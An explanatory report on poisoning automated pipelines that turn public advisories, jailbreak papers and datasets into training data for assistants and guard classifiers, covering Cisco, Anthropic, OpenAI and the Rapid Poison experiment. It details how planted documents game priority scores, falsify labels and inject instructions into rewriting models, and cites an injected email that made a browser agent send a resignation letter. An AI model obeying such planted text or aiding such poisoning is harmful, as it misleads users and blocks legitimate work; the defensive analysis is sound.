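# Poisoning pipelines that automatically turn public reports into training data

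## How a public report becomes training data

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, computing at each step which fragment is likely to come next. The computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Developers train in two broad phases. In pretraining, the first and largest, they adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the text in a very large collection, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines the two terms in much the same way.

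Strangers write most of the web text in training data. The AI company Anthropic points out that anyone with a personal website or blog can publish something that may end up in a model's training data. Data poisoning means deliberately changing how a model behaves by getting chosen material into that data.

An intake pipeline collects public documents, selects some of them, turns them into training examples and updates a model, in some cases every day, so a stranger's text can reach the model sooner. Developers build such pipelines to keep models up to date with new information, such as a software flaw found last week. *VLAI* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) describes a pipeline at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre that imports notices of software flaws every hour and, once a day, retrains a model that estimates how severe each flaw is. Researchers have also built language models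 that fine-tune themselves on web pages and security advisories.

The need is greatest where attackers keep changing their methods. Many companies that offer a language model also run a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. The guards in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* check both what a user sends and what the model returns. People write jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, and share them online. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. It proposed watching for new jailbreaks and retraining after seeing a handful, rather than looking for a perfect filter. Under that plan, defenders use strangers' attack reports as material for retraining.

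### The attacker and the three aims

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. Fernpost is a file-sharing program with a built-in AI assistant. A researcher finds a flaw in it and publishes a security advisory, a short public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The flaw affects version 4.2 but not version 4.3. The advisory also includes three sample prompts that attackers send to Fernpost's assistant, each asking it to check a backup script with attack code hidden inside. A security firm's intake pipeline collects such advisories and uses them to update two models, an assistant that answers administrators' questions and a guard classifier that screens prompts.

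Now someone else publishes a second advisory about the same flaw. This one is a planted document, meaning that its author wrote it to influence a model that will train on it. Like any member of the public, the author can post on forums, register accounts, file reports, upload papers and use the finished model as a customer, but cannot log in to the firm's servers, edit its dataset or change its training code. In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, the author has training data control (the power to insert or modify training samples) but not model control (the power to change the weights). Even the training data control is indirect, because the firm's software and staff determine what happens to the text.

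Outsiders can get material into training data without breaking into the developer's systems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes attackers who buy expired web domains that a dataset's list of links still points to, or who edit Wikipedia just before someone takes the snapshot used for training. Both methods address the attacker's main difficulty, which according to Anthropic is getting material included at all, more than producing enough of it.

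Whoever wrote the second Fernpost advisory may want to give the model a false belief, in the loose sense that the model repeats a false claim as fact. The planted advisory lists 4.2 as the safe version, the assistant passes this on, and administrators stop updating one version too early. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a list of security risks for language models, includes a similar scenario in which a competitor creates falsified documents for training.

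An attacker could also use the advisory to cause two kinds of error in the guard classifier. The advisory could present ordinary requests to check a backup script as signs of an attack. If the classifier learns this, its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, rises for those requests, and paying customers find their work blocked. Or the advisory could describe a real attack prompt as a routine test that defenders can ignore, so that the classifier lets harmful requests through. In NIST's terms, the false belief is an integrity violation, the wrongful blocking is closest to an availability breakdown, and letting harmful requests through is misuse enablement. A firm that responds to missed attacks by making its classifier stricter will usually block more harmless requests too.

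### Five stages from page to model

The five stages are collection, selection, conversion into examples, training and release. Real systems merge or reorder some of these stages but do much the same work.

Collection is the most mechanical step. A program visits a list of sources on a schedule and copies what is new. VLAI does this hourly, and the Cisco system described in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does it nightly. The material is mostly threat intelligence, meaning reports about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, which defenders use to protect computer systems. The program can check that a record is well formed and not a duplicate, but it cannot check whether Fernpost 4.2 is safe.

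GitHub, the code-hosting company, reviews many of the advisories in its public database for validity. It publishes others automatically from the US National Vulnerability Database without checking them for validity or completeness. VLAI imports from both databases, so one false record could arrive twice and look like two independent reports unless the software matches the copies.

An attacker can get a page into open web search even more easily. The platform in *MCPThreatHive* (2026) monitors threats to a protocol for connecting models to outside tools. It combines web search with news feeds, new research papers and both of those databases. When a query returns too few results, the software automatically loosens it. This is a reasonable way to improve coverage, but it also means that a planted page on an obscure topic competes with few others.

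At the selection step, a person or a program decides which of the collected documents matter. The planted Fernpost advisory looks like a good candidate because it names a real program and a new attack. In some pipelines, a person makes the choice. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline behind a guard classifier at the security company Sangfor, where staff gather new jailbreak techniques from customer feedback, internal tests, preprints (papers posted before peer review) and security forums. They write a description of each technique and attach at least 30 examples. A person making the selection can ask who posted the report and whether the attack works.

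Using a model to select reports adds the risk of prompt injection, in which the model obeys text inside a document as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. This is possible because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. An attacker could likewise hide an instruction in the Fernpost advisory for the selecting model to rate it urgent and reliable. A planted document can also work without a hidden instruction if it contains a false statement that nobody checks.

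Conversion puts the chosen text into the format that training requires. For the assistant, the advisory becomes questions and answers ("Which version of Fernpost fixes the flaw?"). For the guard classifier, it becomes prompts labelled safe or unsafe. In VLAI, each example pairs the description of a flaw with a severity class derived from an existing score. An attacker may control the description but not the score, which is a real obstacle. That obstacle is weaker since NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely add its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the record had already given one.

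Three sample prompts are too few to train a classifier, so pipelines commonly have a language model write more, based on the collected document. Training examples written by a model are called synthetic data. Peng and colleagues had a model first summarise the strategy of an observed jailbreak and then write new prompts in the same style with other harmful goals, with a thousand attempts for each strategy. Sangfor's pipeline produces about 4,000 examples per round, half harmful and half harmless. It also rewrites harmless requests in the style of the new attack, so that the classifier does not learn to treat the style itself as dangerous.

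With synthetic data, the attacker no longer writes the training examples, so a detail that the attack depends on may be lost in the rewriting. But whatever survives is repeated across many examples. Checks at this stage may not help. In Sangfor's system, a second model checks each example's format and label using the same description of the threat that guided the writing. If that description is wrong, examples that repeat the error can pass the check.

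The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or shaped. If 200 of 4,000 examples come from the planted advisory, the rate is 5 percent of that batch. The same 200 would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining collection of billions of documents, so a rate means little unless one knows which dataset it refers to. Anthropic objects to using the rate for pretraining in particular, because larger models train on more text, and an attacker who had to supply a fixed percentage of it would need more poisoned material than would probably ever exist. The number of poisoned documents is often more informative.

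During training, software runs the examples through the model and adjusts the weights so that the desired outputs become more likely. For VLAI, this meant five passes through the examples in about six hours. Developers usually check the model by scoring it on examples they held back from training. VLAI's held-back set contains about 60,000 of 610,000 records, and one false advisory cannot visibly change an average over that many. Because the held-back records come from the same sources, a falsehood that someone filed many times would also appear in the test as the correct answer.

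Release is the developer's last chance to notice the poisoning. The developer can compare the new model with the old one, measure the false positive rate and try known attacks. The planted advisory is no longer visible at this stage, so a test will reveal its effect only if it happens to include a question about Fernpost or a request to check a backup script. The amount of testing varies. VLAI's new model goes automatically to a public repository, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe no human approval before this step, though they do advise analysts to treat the model's estimates as provisional.

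### Reading a falsehood and learning it

Many systems stay current through retrieval, without any training. When someone asks a question, software looks up documents and places them in the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "resource control" for an attacker's ability to modify what a model reads while it runs. A single planted page can give its author both resource control and training data control, since one firm may use the page for both retrieval and training.

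A planted advisory is harder to remove from an assistant that trained on it than from one that retrieves it. Suppose that on Monday an administrator asks whether Fernpost 4.2 is safe. An assistant with retrieval finds the advisory and answers yes. On Tuesday the firm discovers the fraud and blocks the page. The assistant then answers from other sources, and the falsehood is gone if no copy of the page survives elsewhere. An assistant that trained on the advisory over the weekend also answers yes on Monday, but blocking the page does not correct it because the model has already learned the answer. The false answer stays until the firm trains the model on corrections or retrains it without the bad examples.

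Exact unlearning, in the NIST taxonomy, means retraining a model from scratch or from a version saved before the poisoning. It gives stronger guarantees than adjusting the finished weights but takes more computing. The firm must also know which examples came from the planted advisory, so it needs to have kept their provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from, who made it and what was done to it. How the pipeline retrains also affects whether an error persists. VLAI fine-tunes the same base model each day on the whole dataset, so a record deleted today should not affect tomorrow's model. At Sangfor, each version of the guard starts from the previous one, so an error can carry over until later training happens to overwrite it.

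Prompt injection is usually grouped with retrieval attacks because it acts on a model while the model reads. In an intake pipeline, it can also have a lasting effect, because a hidden instruction in a report can influence the model that selects or rewrites documents and so change another model that is later trained on them.

### Speed against checking

These pipelines are meant to save time, and every check adds to the time they take. At Sangfor, preparing the guard for one new threat by hand took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the staff managed three or four threats a month. The automated loop takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Ming and colleagues involve people at only two points, to confirm that a threat is worth a round of training and to take over when the loop cannot finish on its own. Nobody is reading all 4,000 examples, since two hours would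 allow less than two seconds for each.

The sources also struggle to keep up with the volume of reports. Reports of software flaws to the US vulnerability database rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST. Its analysts added severity scores and other details to nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have given priority to records that meet certain criteria. The other records still appear in the database with no analysis scheduled, and any pipeline can collect them.

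Waiting before training on new reports would help against planted documents. If Fernpost's makers spot the false advisory on the third day and get it withdrawn, a firm that holds new reports for a week never trains on it, while a firm that retrains every night has already released two models trained on it. However, the firm that waits also leaves its customers without a defence against the real attack for a week.

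## Cisco's nightly intake of papers and security feeds

The network equipment company Cisco sells AI Defense, a security product that includes guard classifiers for its customers' language models. In September 2025, Swanda and colleagues at Cisco described the intake pipeline behind the product's protections. It collects much the same material as the pipelines at Sangfor and in Luxembourg, but trained analysts do more of the work between a new report and a change to the product. Swanda and colleagues report no attempt to poison the system and no experiment with planted documents, so its weak points must be inferred from the design.

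Like Peng and colleagues, Cisco relies on a fast response rather than a perfect filter, because guard classifiers tend to misjudge attacks unlike the ones they trained on. It tries to shorten the time between an attack's publication and the first protection against it. In one example from Cisco's post about the system, researchers posted a paper on a new jailbreak to arXiv, a public preprint server, on 9 April. By 12 April, Cisco had added examples of the attack to its testing product and detection logic to its guard product. Two weeks later, its staff used the attack in a test of a customer's models. Three days is too short for peer review and usually too short for another laboratory to repeat the work.

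Software and people divide the work as follows.

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copies the last 24 hours of papers and feeds every night | Can add other sources by hand |
| Scoring | Scores each document and archives the low scorers | Can correct the labels |
| Analysis | Drafts a report with a language model | Check and finish the report |
| Detection rules | Suggests patterns and tests finished rules | Write the rules |
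| Attack examples | Generates them in bulk | Identify the technique first |
| Labelling | Combines labels from several sources | Label a selected sample |

### Collection and scoring

The nightly program covers three arXiv categories (artificial intelligence, security, and language processing), along with security blogs, vulnerability databases and commercial threat intelligence feeds. Cisco's own researchers add unpublished findings. The software removes duplicates, and a tool called Jina Reader extracts and summarises the text.

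Only the collection runs nightly. Swanda and colleagues give no fixed schedule for retraining, which they describe as slow and expensive. Updated models then go through a staged release. A false advisory collected tonight will therefore not affect a classifier tomorrow, whereas at the Luxembourg centre it could.

The software then compares each document with Cisco's list of priorities, which scores specific models and attack techniques. Leading models score higher because attackers have more to gain from breaking them. Indirect prompt injection, the kind hidden in a document, scores high because it is common and can do serious damage. Cisco can also add a temporary priority for 30, 60 or 90 days.

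A formula combines these scores with two others to give the document's priority, P:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

- T is the average priority of the attack techniques in the document. Swanda and colleagues' definition also mentions the affected models here, which would count them twice, but their explanation of the weights treats T as techniques alone.
- M is the average priority of the affected models or applications.
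- S is the credibility of the source, meaning the reputation of the place where the information appeared. Papers on arXiv get a lower score because they have not been through peer review and are sometimes theoretical.
- E is ease of implementation. It combines how easily the attack works and how likely attackers are to use it with two practical matters: whether a simple detection rule could catch it, and whether data or code for training is available.

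The weights add up to 3, so dividing by 3 gives a result between 0 and 5.

This example uses invented scores and assumes that each component also runs from 0 to 5. A preprint describes a high-priority technique against a high-priority model and makes the technique look very easy to use, so T, M and E are all 5. The source has low credibility, so S is 1. The priority is (5 + 2.5 + 1 + 2.5) / 3, or 3.67. If the same text came from the most credible kind of source, with S at 5, the priority would be 5.0.

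The drop in credibility from 5 to 1 lowers the document's score by 1.33 points. The other two thirds of the weight depend largely on the document's own account of which models the attack affects, what kind of attack it is and how easy it is to carry out. A report from the most credible source, with S at 5, about a moderately important technique, with T, M and E all at 3, would score (3 + 1.5 + 5 + 1.5) / 3 = 3.67, the same as a dramatic preprint from an unknown author.

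Cisco sets the priorities, but an author chooses which of them to write about. Whoever wrote the planted Fernpost advisory could name a leading model as the one behind Fernpost's assistant, call the attack indirect prompt injection and state that anyone could carry it out. They could also attach code, since available code raises an attack's score. E. Swanda and colleagues describe no test of whether an attack works before the software scores it.

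Honest research on a new technique can score lower, because a technique that is not on the list gets the lowest score for T. If the lowest score is 0 and the other numbers in the first example stay the same, the priority falls from 3.67 to 2.0. The formula gives higher priority to documents about threats that Cisco already worries about, and an attacker can write such a document more easily than a researcher can make a new discovery fit the list.

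An author may also be able to raise S. If a respected security blog writes up the preprint, the program could collect the blog post as a separate document with a higher credibility score. Software that looks for duplicates might miss the connection because the wording differs.

Documents that score above certain thresholds go to an analyst, and the software archives the rest for possible later use. Swanda and colleagues do not publish the thresholds, so nobody outside Cisco can tell whether 3.67 is enough. Even a high score only gets a document into the analyst's queue. If the analyst rejects it, the attacker has done nothing more than waste some of Cisco's working time.

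### What the analysts check

When an analyst picks a document from the queue, a language model can draft the first report. The draft summarises the threat, explains the technique, gives an example and suggests ways to detect it. It also lists the affected models and the attack's success rate as reported by whoever wrote the document.

The analyst then checks the draft for accuracy and completeness against the original source. This catches the model's misreadings and fabrications, and gives the analyst a chance to notice if a hidden instruction has distorted the draft. The check works less well when the source itself is false. If the planted Fernpost advisory lists version 4.2 as safe and the draft repeats this, the analyst will find no discrepancy between them.

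Analysts bring their own knowledge, and some of their other duties make a false report easier to catch. They compare each attack with earlier reports to see whether existing protection already covers it. They also look for harmless requests that a new protection might block and consider the effect on customers' work. An analyst who asks whether administrators often want a backup script checked would find the problem with the Fernpost advisory, even without knowing that someone planted it. Swanda and colleagues do not say how often analysts reject a document at this stage or how long they spend on each one.

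The quickest protection Cisco gets from a report is a detection rule. Cisco writes its rules in YARA, a tool that security staff originally used to recognise malicious software by patterns in files. A YARA rule matches text that contains certain words or sequences in a certain combination. Software suggests possible patterns for a rule, a person writes the rule, and software then tests it on Cisco's stored prompts to see whether it would block legitimate ones.

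Adding a rule doesn't change the classifier's weights, and Cisco can withdraw the rule by returning to the previous rule set. A bad rule based on the Fernpost advisory might block every request to check a backup script. The test would reveal this if the stored prompts include enough such requests, which is likely for a common task but less likely for an obscure one. Rules can still affect the weights later, because Cisco uses rule matches as evidence when it labels training data.

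### From one technique to many training examples

Rules work best against attacks that follow a fixed template. For more varied attacks, Cisco trains classifiers on examples that a program generates. The program applies attack techniques to a set of harmful requests, producing single prompts or whole conversations. When analysts identify a new technique, Cisco adds it as a plug-in that can be applied to every request in the set.

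Swanda and colleagues present this as a way to train on an attack before anyone has collected enough real cases of it. This is useful because a defence built only after there are many victims arrives late. But it also lets a technique shape the training data when the only evidence for it is the document that announced it.

The arrangement limits what a planted document can do, however, because Cisco supplies the harmful requests and the document supplies at most the technique. An attacker cannot easily teach the classifier that an attack is harmless, since the program is built to produce attacks. A more plausible aim is to make the classifier block harmless requests. If the "technique" closely resembles the way administrators ordinarily ask for help with backup scripts, the program will produce many harmful examples in that style, and the classifier may learn to flag harmless requests written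 the same way. Sangfor tries to prevent this by generating harmless requests in the same style. Swanda and colleagues describe no such step, though Cisco's data does include real customer prompts where customers permit it.

Cisco would have a reasonable chance of cleaning up afterwards. The program records the technique, the type of harm and the settings behind each example. If analysts later decide that the Fernpost technique was bogus, they can find all the examples made with it and leave them out of the next round of training. They may find out fairly soon, because the same program supports Cisco's red team, the staff who attack models to find weaknesses, and an invented attack is likely to work poorly when they try it.

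### Public datasets and the labels on them

A stranger can also supply ready-made training examples. Swanda and colleagues write that Cisco's data platform gathers "all known publicly available datasets on the internet that are deemed relevant". They list sources such as GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. They don't mention the priority formula or the analyst queue when describing this route, and they don't explain who or what decides whether a dataset is relevant.

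In the talk *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, Cisco's head of AI threat intelligence, Chang (2026), counted more than 450,000 third-party datasets on Hugging Face and named data poisoning among their dangers.

Unlike a preprint, a public dataset usually comes with labels, which an attacker can falsify. Someone who wants to get attacks past the classifier can publish a dataset that includes real attack prompts marked as harmless.

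Cisco combines those labels with other evidence to compute a "golden label" for each prompt, the answer it will treat as correct in training and testing. The other evidence comes from several language models with labelling instructions, human labellers and matches with detection rules. If a dataset marks a Fernpost attack as harmless while three models label it harmful, the original label is outnumbered. The disagreement may also send the prompt to a human labeller, who receives samples with low or borderline confidence as well as detections from real customer traffic. Swanda and colleagues do not publish how much weight each source carries.

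The protection depends on the sources being independent, and they may not be. Suppose whoever planted the advisory also publishes a dataset in which ordinary requests to check backup scripts are labelled "attack". If an analyst has already written a rule based on the advisory, the rule matches those requests. Two of the four kinds of evidence then agree, but both come from the same person. Agreement tends to raise confidence, so the platform is less likely to send the requests for human review. The platform also translates prompts into other languages, so one mislabelled request could become several.

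Mislabelling harmless prompts is especially damaging. Swanda and colleagues point out that a labelling error rate above their target false positive rate would be unworkable. If a company wants its classifier to flag no more than one harmless prompt in 1,000, it cannot train or even measure that classifier with labels that are wrong for five in 1,000. Even a low average error rate would not rule out poisoning, because wrong labels confined to prompts about backup scripts could be a tiny share of all labels.

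### Language models as labellers

Cisco has since been reducing how much labelling people do. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with documents that contain rules, exceptions and worked examples and can run to more than 300 lines. A language model reads the whole document for every conversation and produces the golden label. People decide what the category should cover and approve changes to the text. Cisco is moving its full safety taxonomy to this method, in which the expert works "without hand-labeling conversations".

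The main argument for the change is that people cannot keep such a long document in mind. Berlin and Swanda gave the same definitions to human labellers and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then compared their labels on 392 conversations from a public safety benchmark. Three people disagreed about whether the user was trying to commit or get help with a nonviolent crime at a rate of 301 per 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the three models. The rates were much closer for harassment, at 43 for people and 38 for models. In cases where most people disagreed with most models, Berlin and Swanda found that people often chose one category when several applied, or flagged something that merely sounded harmful.

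This should make mislabelled public datasets less dangerous, because a model that applies Cisco's definition doesn't need the label a stranger attached. The longer definitions also contain explicit exceptions for security questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which a model using a short definition tends to flag by mistake. A request to check a backup script could easily be one of these questions.

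Agreement between models is still limited evidence that their answer is right. Berlin and Swanda warn that models from the same company or generation may share biases, which would lead them to agree on a wrong answer. They tested three categories of harmful content but no jailbreak techniques, although Cisco has defined those too. Model size also matters. When the smallest OpenAI model in the study disagreed with Anthropic's, the OpenAI model was flagging too much in 93 percent of cases, typically because it reacted to a harmful keyword and missed the exception that followed.

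The definitions become a more valuable target. Berlin and Swanda say one reason to revise a definition is a new attack pattern that falls between existing categories, and a planted report could appear to describe such a pattern. A model drafts the revision, and if a person accepts it, software regenerates the labelling instructions, customer documentation and test suites from the new text. A bad revision would then affect both the training labels and the tests meant to catch mistakes. The reviewer's decision therefore has a lot of influence, and Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that the drafted changes still sometimes mislead reviewers.

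Cisco has already used its taxonomy to produce the correct answers for a nine-language test of its guard product, which wrongly flagged between 2.3 and 5.8 percent of harmless conversations. Such a test can check whether the classifier follows the taxonomy's definitions, but not whether those definitions are right. A benchmark labeled independently of the taxonomy is more likely to reveal mistakes in them. Cisco reports results from one such benchmark, a set of 80,000 Dutch prompts that the company ML6 put together independently.

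### Automating the step from paper to test

In Cisco's pipeline, an analyst must recognise a technique before the generating program can use it. Other researchers have automated much of that step, but their systems produce tests for models, not training data for classifiers. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a team of language model agents to turn jailbreak papers into runnable test modules and compare each module's success rate with the published one. Later that year, *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automatically converted such papers into reusable test packages that link the main claims to where they appear in the source.

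Fang and colleagues' system reproduced 30 attacks with no human involvement, taking 28 minutes per attack on average. Running each attack gives it a check that Cisco's priority score lacks, because a made-up technique should fall well short of the success rate in its paper. When the result is more than ten percentage points below that rate, the system looks for a fault in its own code and tries the module again. That is sensible for honest papers, where a missing detail is the usual cause, but with a fraudulent paper the system would spend extra effort before reporting the gap.

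Wu and colleagues' automated checks look for missing information, vague steps and broken references. They can accept a candidate, reject it or flag it for a reviewer. A false paper with clear steps and valid references could pass, because the checks compare the package with the paper but don't test whether the paper is true.

Fang and colleagues list protection against hostile papers as future work. They note that a paper or its code may contain prompt injection aimed at the agents that read it, and recommend treating both as "untrusted inputs". This protection would be more important if a company connected such a converter to a generator like Cisco's, because a stranger's technique could then reach the training data before anyone had read the paper.

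## Poisoning a jailbreak filter that retrains on new attacks

Rapid Response, a method Peng and colleagues published in November 2024, uses a language model to rewrite a newly seen jailbreak into many variants, then trains a guard classifier on them. Unlike Cisco's pipeline, it does not need an analyst to identify the technique first. In 2026, researchers planted jailbreaks in a laboratory copy of this pipeline, and the retrained classifier blocked 98 percent of harmless questions about professional law.

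### The method without an attacker

Peng and colleagues tested Rapid Response on six kinds of jailbreak, including one that hides the harmful request in a cipher and one that works up to it over several turns of conversation. The jailbreaks targeted three language models, each protected by Meta's guard classifier, Llama Guard 2. Rapid Response assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact, perhaps because a slower model or a person reviews the answers.

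They compared five ways of using the variants, including text-matching rules and examples shown to the guard each time it checks a prompt. Fine-tuning the guard worked best. Training it on variants of one example of each kind of attack cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For modified attacks, such as a cipher the guard had not trained on, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15.

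Much of the guard's improvement came from training on variants of the observed jailbreaks. When the researchers simply repeated the jailbreaks instead of rewriting them, 12 percent of attacks got past the fine-tuned guard. With 1,000 rewriting attempts for each kind of jailbreak, that fell to about 1.3 percent. The choice of rewriting model mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40 percent, and the improvement was uneven. A developer therefore has good reason to generate as many variants as it can, but doing so also gives more influence to any planted jailbreak that reaches the rewriting model.

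Peng and colleagues also trained the guard on harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to keep it from blocking too much. They then set the guard's threshold so that the system refused about the same share of requests as before. Refusals on WildChat rose only slightly. They warned that attackers who learned how a particular system worked might design attacks to exploit it, and left that question to later research.

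### Anthropic's version

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These are meant to stop people from using the model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a plan in which staff rank newly found jailbreaks by severity and aim to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks. One technique they can use is to have a model write variants of the jailbreaks.

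Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version of the company's classifiers. The company trained a new classifier on variants of the older half of the prompts and tested it on the newer half, where the attack success rate dropped from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although deploying it could take days longer.

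The new classifier also blocked more harmless material, even though no attacker was involved. On the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought the extra training had probably led the classifier to block more biology in general, and that adding harmless advanced biology examples would help. A planted jailbreak meant to get biology questions blocked would add to the overblocking that retraining already tends to cause, so staff could mistake the result for an ordinary side effect.

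Who could plant a jailbreak depends on where Anthropic looks for new ones. In 2025 its sources included a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws), contractors who watch public forums and black markets, and its own monitoring of how people used the model. By February 2026, it had given the monitoring less priority because the results were not actionable enough. It also knew of no public jailbreak that worked universally against these classifiers, so the forums had probably supplied few of the attacks it cared about most.

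The bounty was busier, with more than 100 active participants a month and payments of up to $45,000. Anthropic approves the participants, has them sign a non-disclosure agreement and gives them access to a model. It can train on their attempts on that model. A saboteur could apply, but getting approved is harder than posting on a forum. Later in 2026, Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of the cybersecurity safeguards on another model, Claude Fable 5, for its staff to review.

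### OpenAI's in-house attacker

OpenAI calls its defence of Atlas a "rapid response loop". Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and send email for the user, and its main danger is prompt injection from web pages and messages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop in which most of the attacks come from an internal OpenAI model. OpenAI trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward.

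The attacker writes a prompt injection, tries it on a simulation of the browser agent, sees the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the text. In one of OpenAI's examples, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user then asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trains the agent on attacks like this one and also improves the safeguards around it.

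In July 2026, OpenAI announced a stronger attacker called GPT-Red, which trains at the same time as the models it attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes each round of training. Software picks a task and a place where an outsider could plausibly have put text, such as a search result or a downloaded file. GPT-Red writes an attack for that place and can test it on the defending model before submitting it. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender falls for a valid attack, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the original task.

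Wallace and colleagues work this way because, they say, human testers and live systems supply too few attacks, so models learn the particular patterns in those attacks and stay vulnerable to others. They do not give poisoning as a reason. GPT-Red found far more attacks. In test scenarios it had not trained on, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for human attackers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message.

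This design gives outsiders fewer ways to poison the training than Rapid Response does. The attacks come from OpenAI's own model, and an attack succeeds only if the defender does something wrong. Rapid Response, by contrast, labels a variant "unsafe" because it came from rewriting a jailbreak, whether or not the text is harmful. OpenAI's defender also loses part of its reward if it abandons harmless work, which discourages blanket refusal.

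Outside attacks can still have some influence. OpenAI says it can take techniques it sees real attackers using and imitate them in the Atlas loop. Ignoring those techniques would be unwise, because an in-house attacker may never think of something outsiders have already found. But an outside attacker has less control when a technique is imitated than when the attacker's exact text is fed to a rewriting model.

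### Eighteen planted jailbreaks

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Rapid Response with newer models and attacked it in *Rapid Poison*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Huang lists both Princeton University and Anthropic as affiliations. The team used Llama Guard 4 as the classifier and versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 for the rewriting. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the rewriting task.

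The pipeline starts with 900 reference jailbreaks, 300 from each of three attack methods. The rewriting model turns them into 3,000 unsafe examples, and the researchers add 3,000 safe ones from WildChat. The attacker is an outsider, like whoever wrote the planted Fernpost advisory, and can alter only some of the references for one method.

Suppose the attacker wants a poisoning rate of 1 percent, which is 60 of the 6,000 training examples. Each group of 300 references produces 1,000 variants, or about 3.33 per reference, so:

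planted references = (0.01 × 6,000) / 3.33 = 18

Eighteen references can produce anywhere from 54 to 72 examples, because the software uses 200 of the 300 references three times each and the other 100 four times. Not all of these examples will be poisoned, since the planted text does not fool the rewriting model every time, so Huang and colleagues treat 1 percent as an upper limit on the true poisoning rate.

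Rewriting multiplies the attacker's contribution and everyone else's by the same factor, so the attacker's share of the data does not change. The 18 planted references are 2 percent of the 900, and the 60 examples are 2 percent of the 3,000 unsafe ones. The attacker's only gain is having to supply 18 texts instead of 60.

A planted jailbreak could make up a larger share of the training data when a developer has seen only one example of a new attack, the situation Peng and colleagues had in mind. With one reference for each of the three methods and 1,000 variants of each reference, variants of a single planted jailbreak could make up a third of the unsafe examples and a sixth of the whole training set. Huang and colleagues warn that one input can expand into hundreds of poisoned examples. That would happen here, but in their own experiment each reference produced only three or four.

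### Teaching the filter to block a subject

The planted text acted as a prompt injection on the rewriting model. The model then produced harmless questions of a kind the attacker chose, and the pipeline labeled them "unsafe" and added them to the training data. When the questions were about law, the classifier learned to block questions about law.

Many of the test questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in dozens of subjects. Huang and colleagues also targeted coding tasks, the names of AI assistants, and text formats such as multiple choice and JSON (a format for structured data). The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the classifier blocked. The poisoning rate was 1 percent for the subjects, formats and names.

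| Target | Blocked on the target | Blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 98% | Included in the average below |
| Average of five subjects | 77.8% | 4.7% of questions on other subjects |
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0 to 23% in other formats |
| Questions in JSON | 100% | 0.1 to 7.7% in other formats |
| Questions in plain text | 90.5% | 0 to 2% in other formats |
| Questions that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of questions that mention Claude |
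| Coding tasks | 100% | 0% of ordinary conversations |

Without poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of the exam questions. After poisoning, it blocked 96 percent of the questions on econometrics, 75 percent on international law and 73 percent on machine learning, but only 47 percent on high school biology. The econometrics attack also made the classifier block questions in other subjects, probably because they share concepts with econometrics.

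The classifier also blocked questions from outside the planted material. That material came from MMLU, but when Huang and colleagues put GPQA questions into the targeted formats, the classifier blocked 98 to 100 percent of those in the structured formats and 85 percent of those in plain text.

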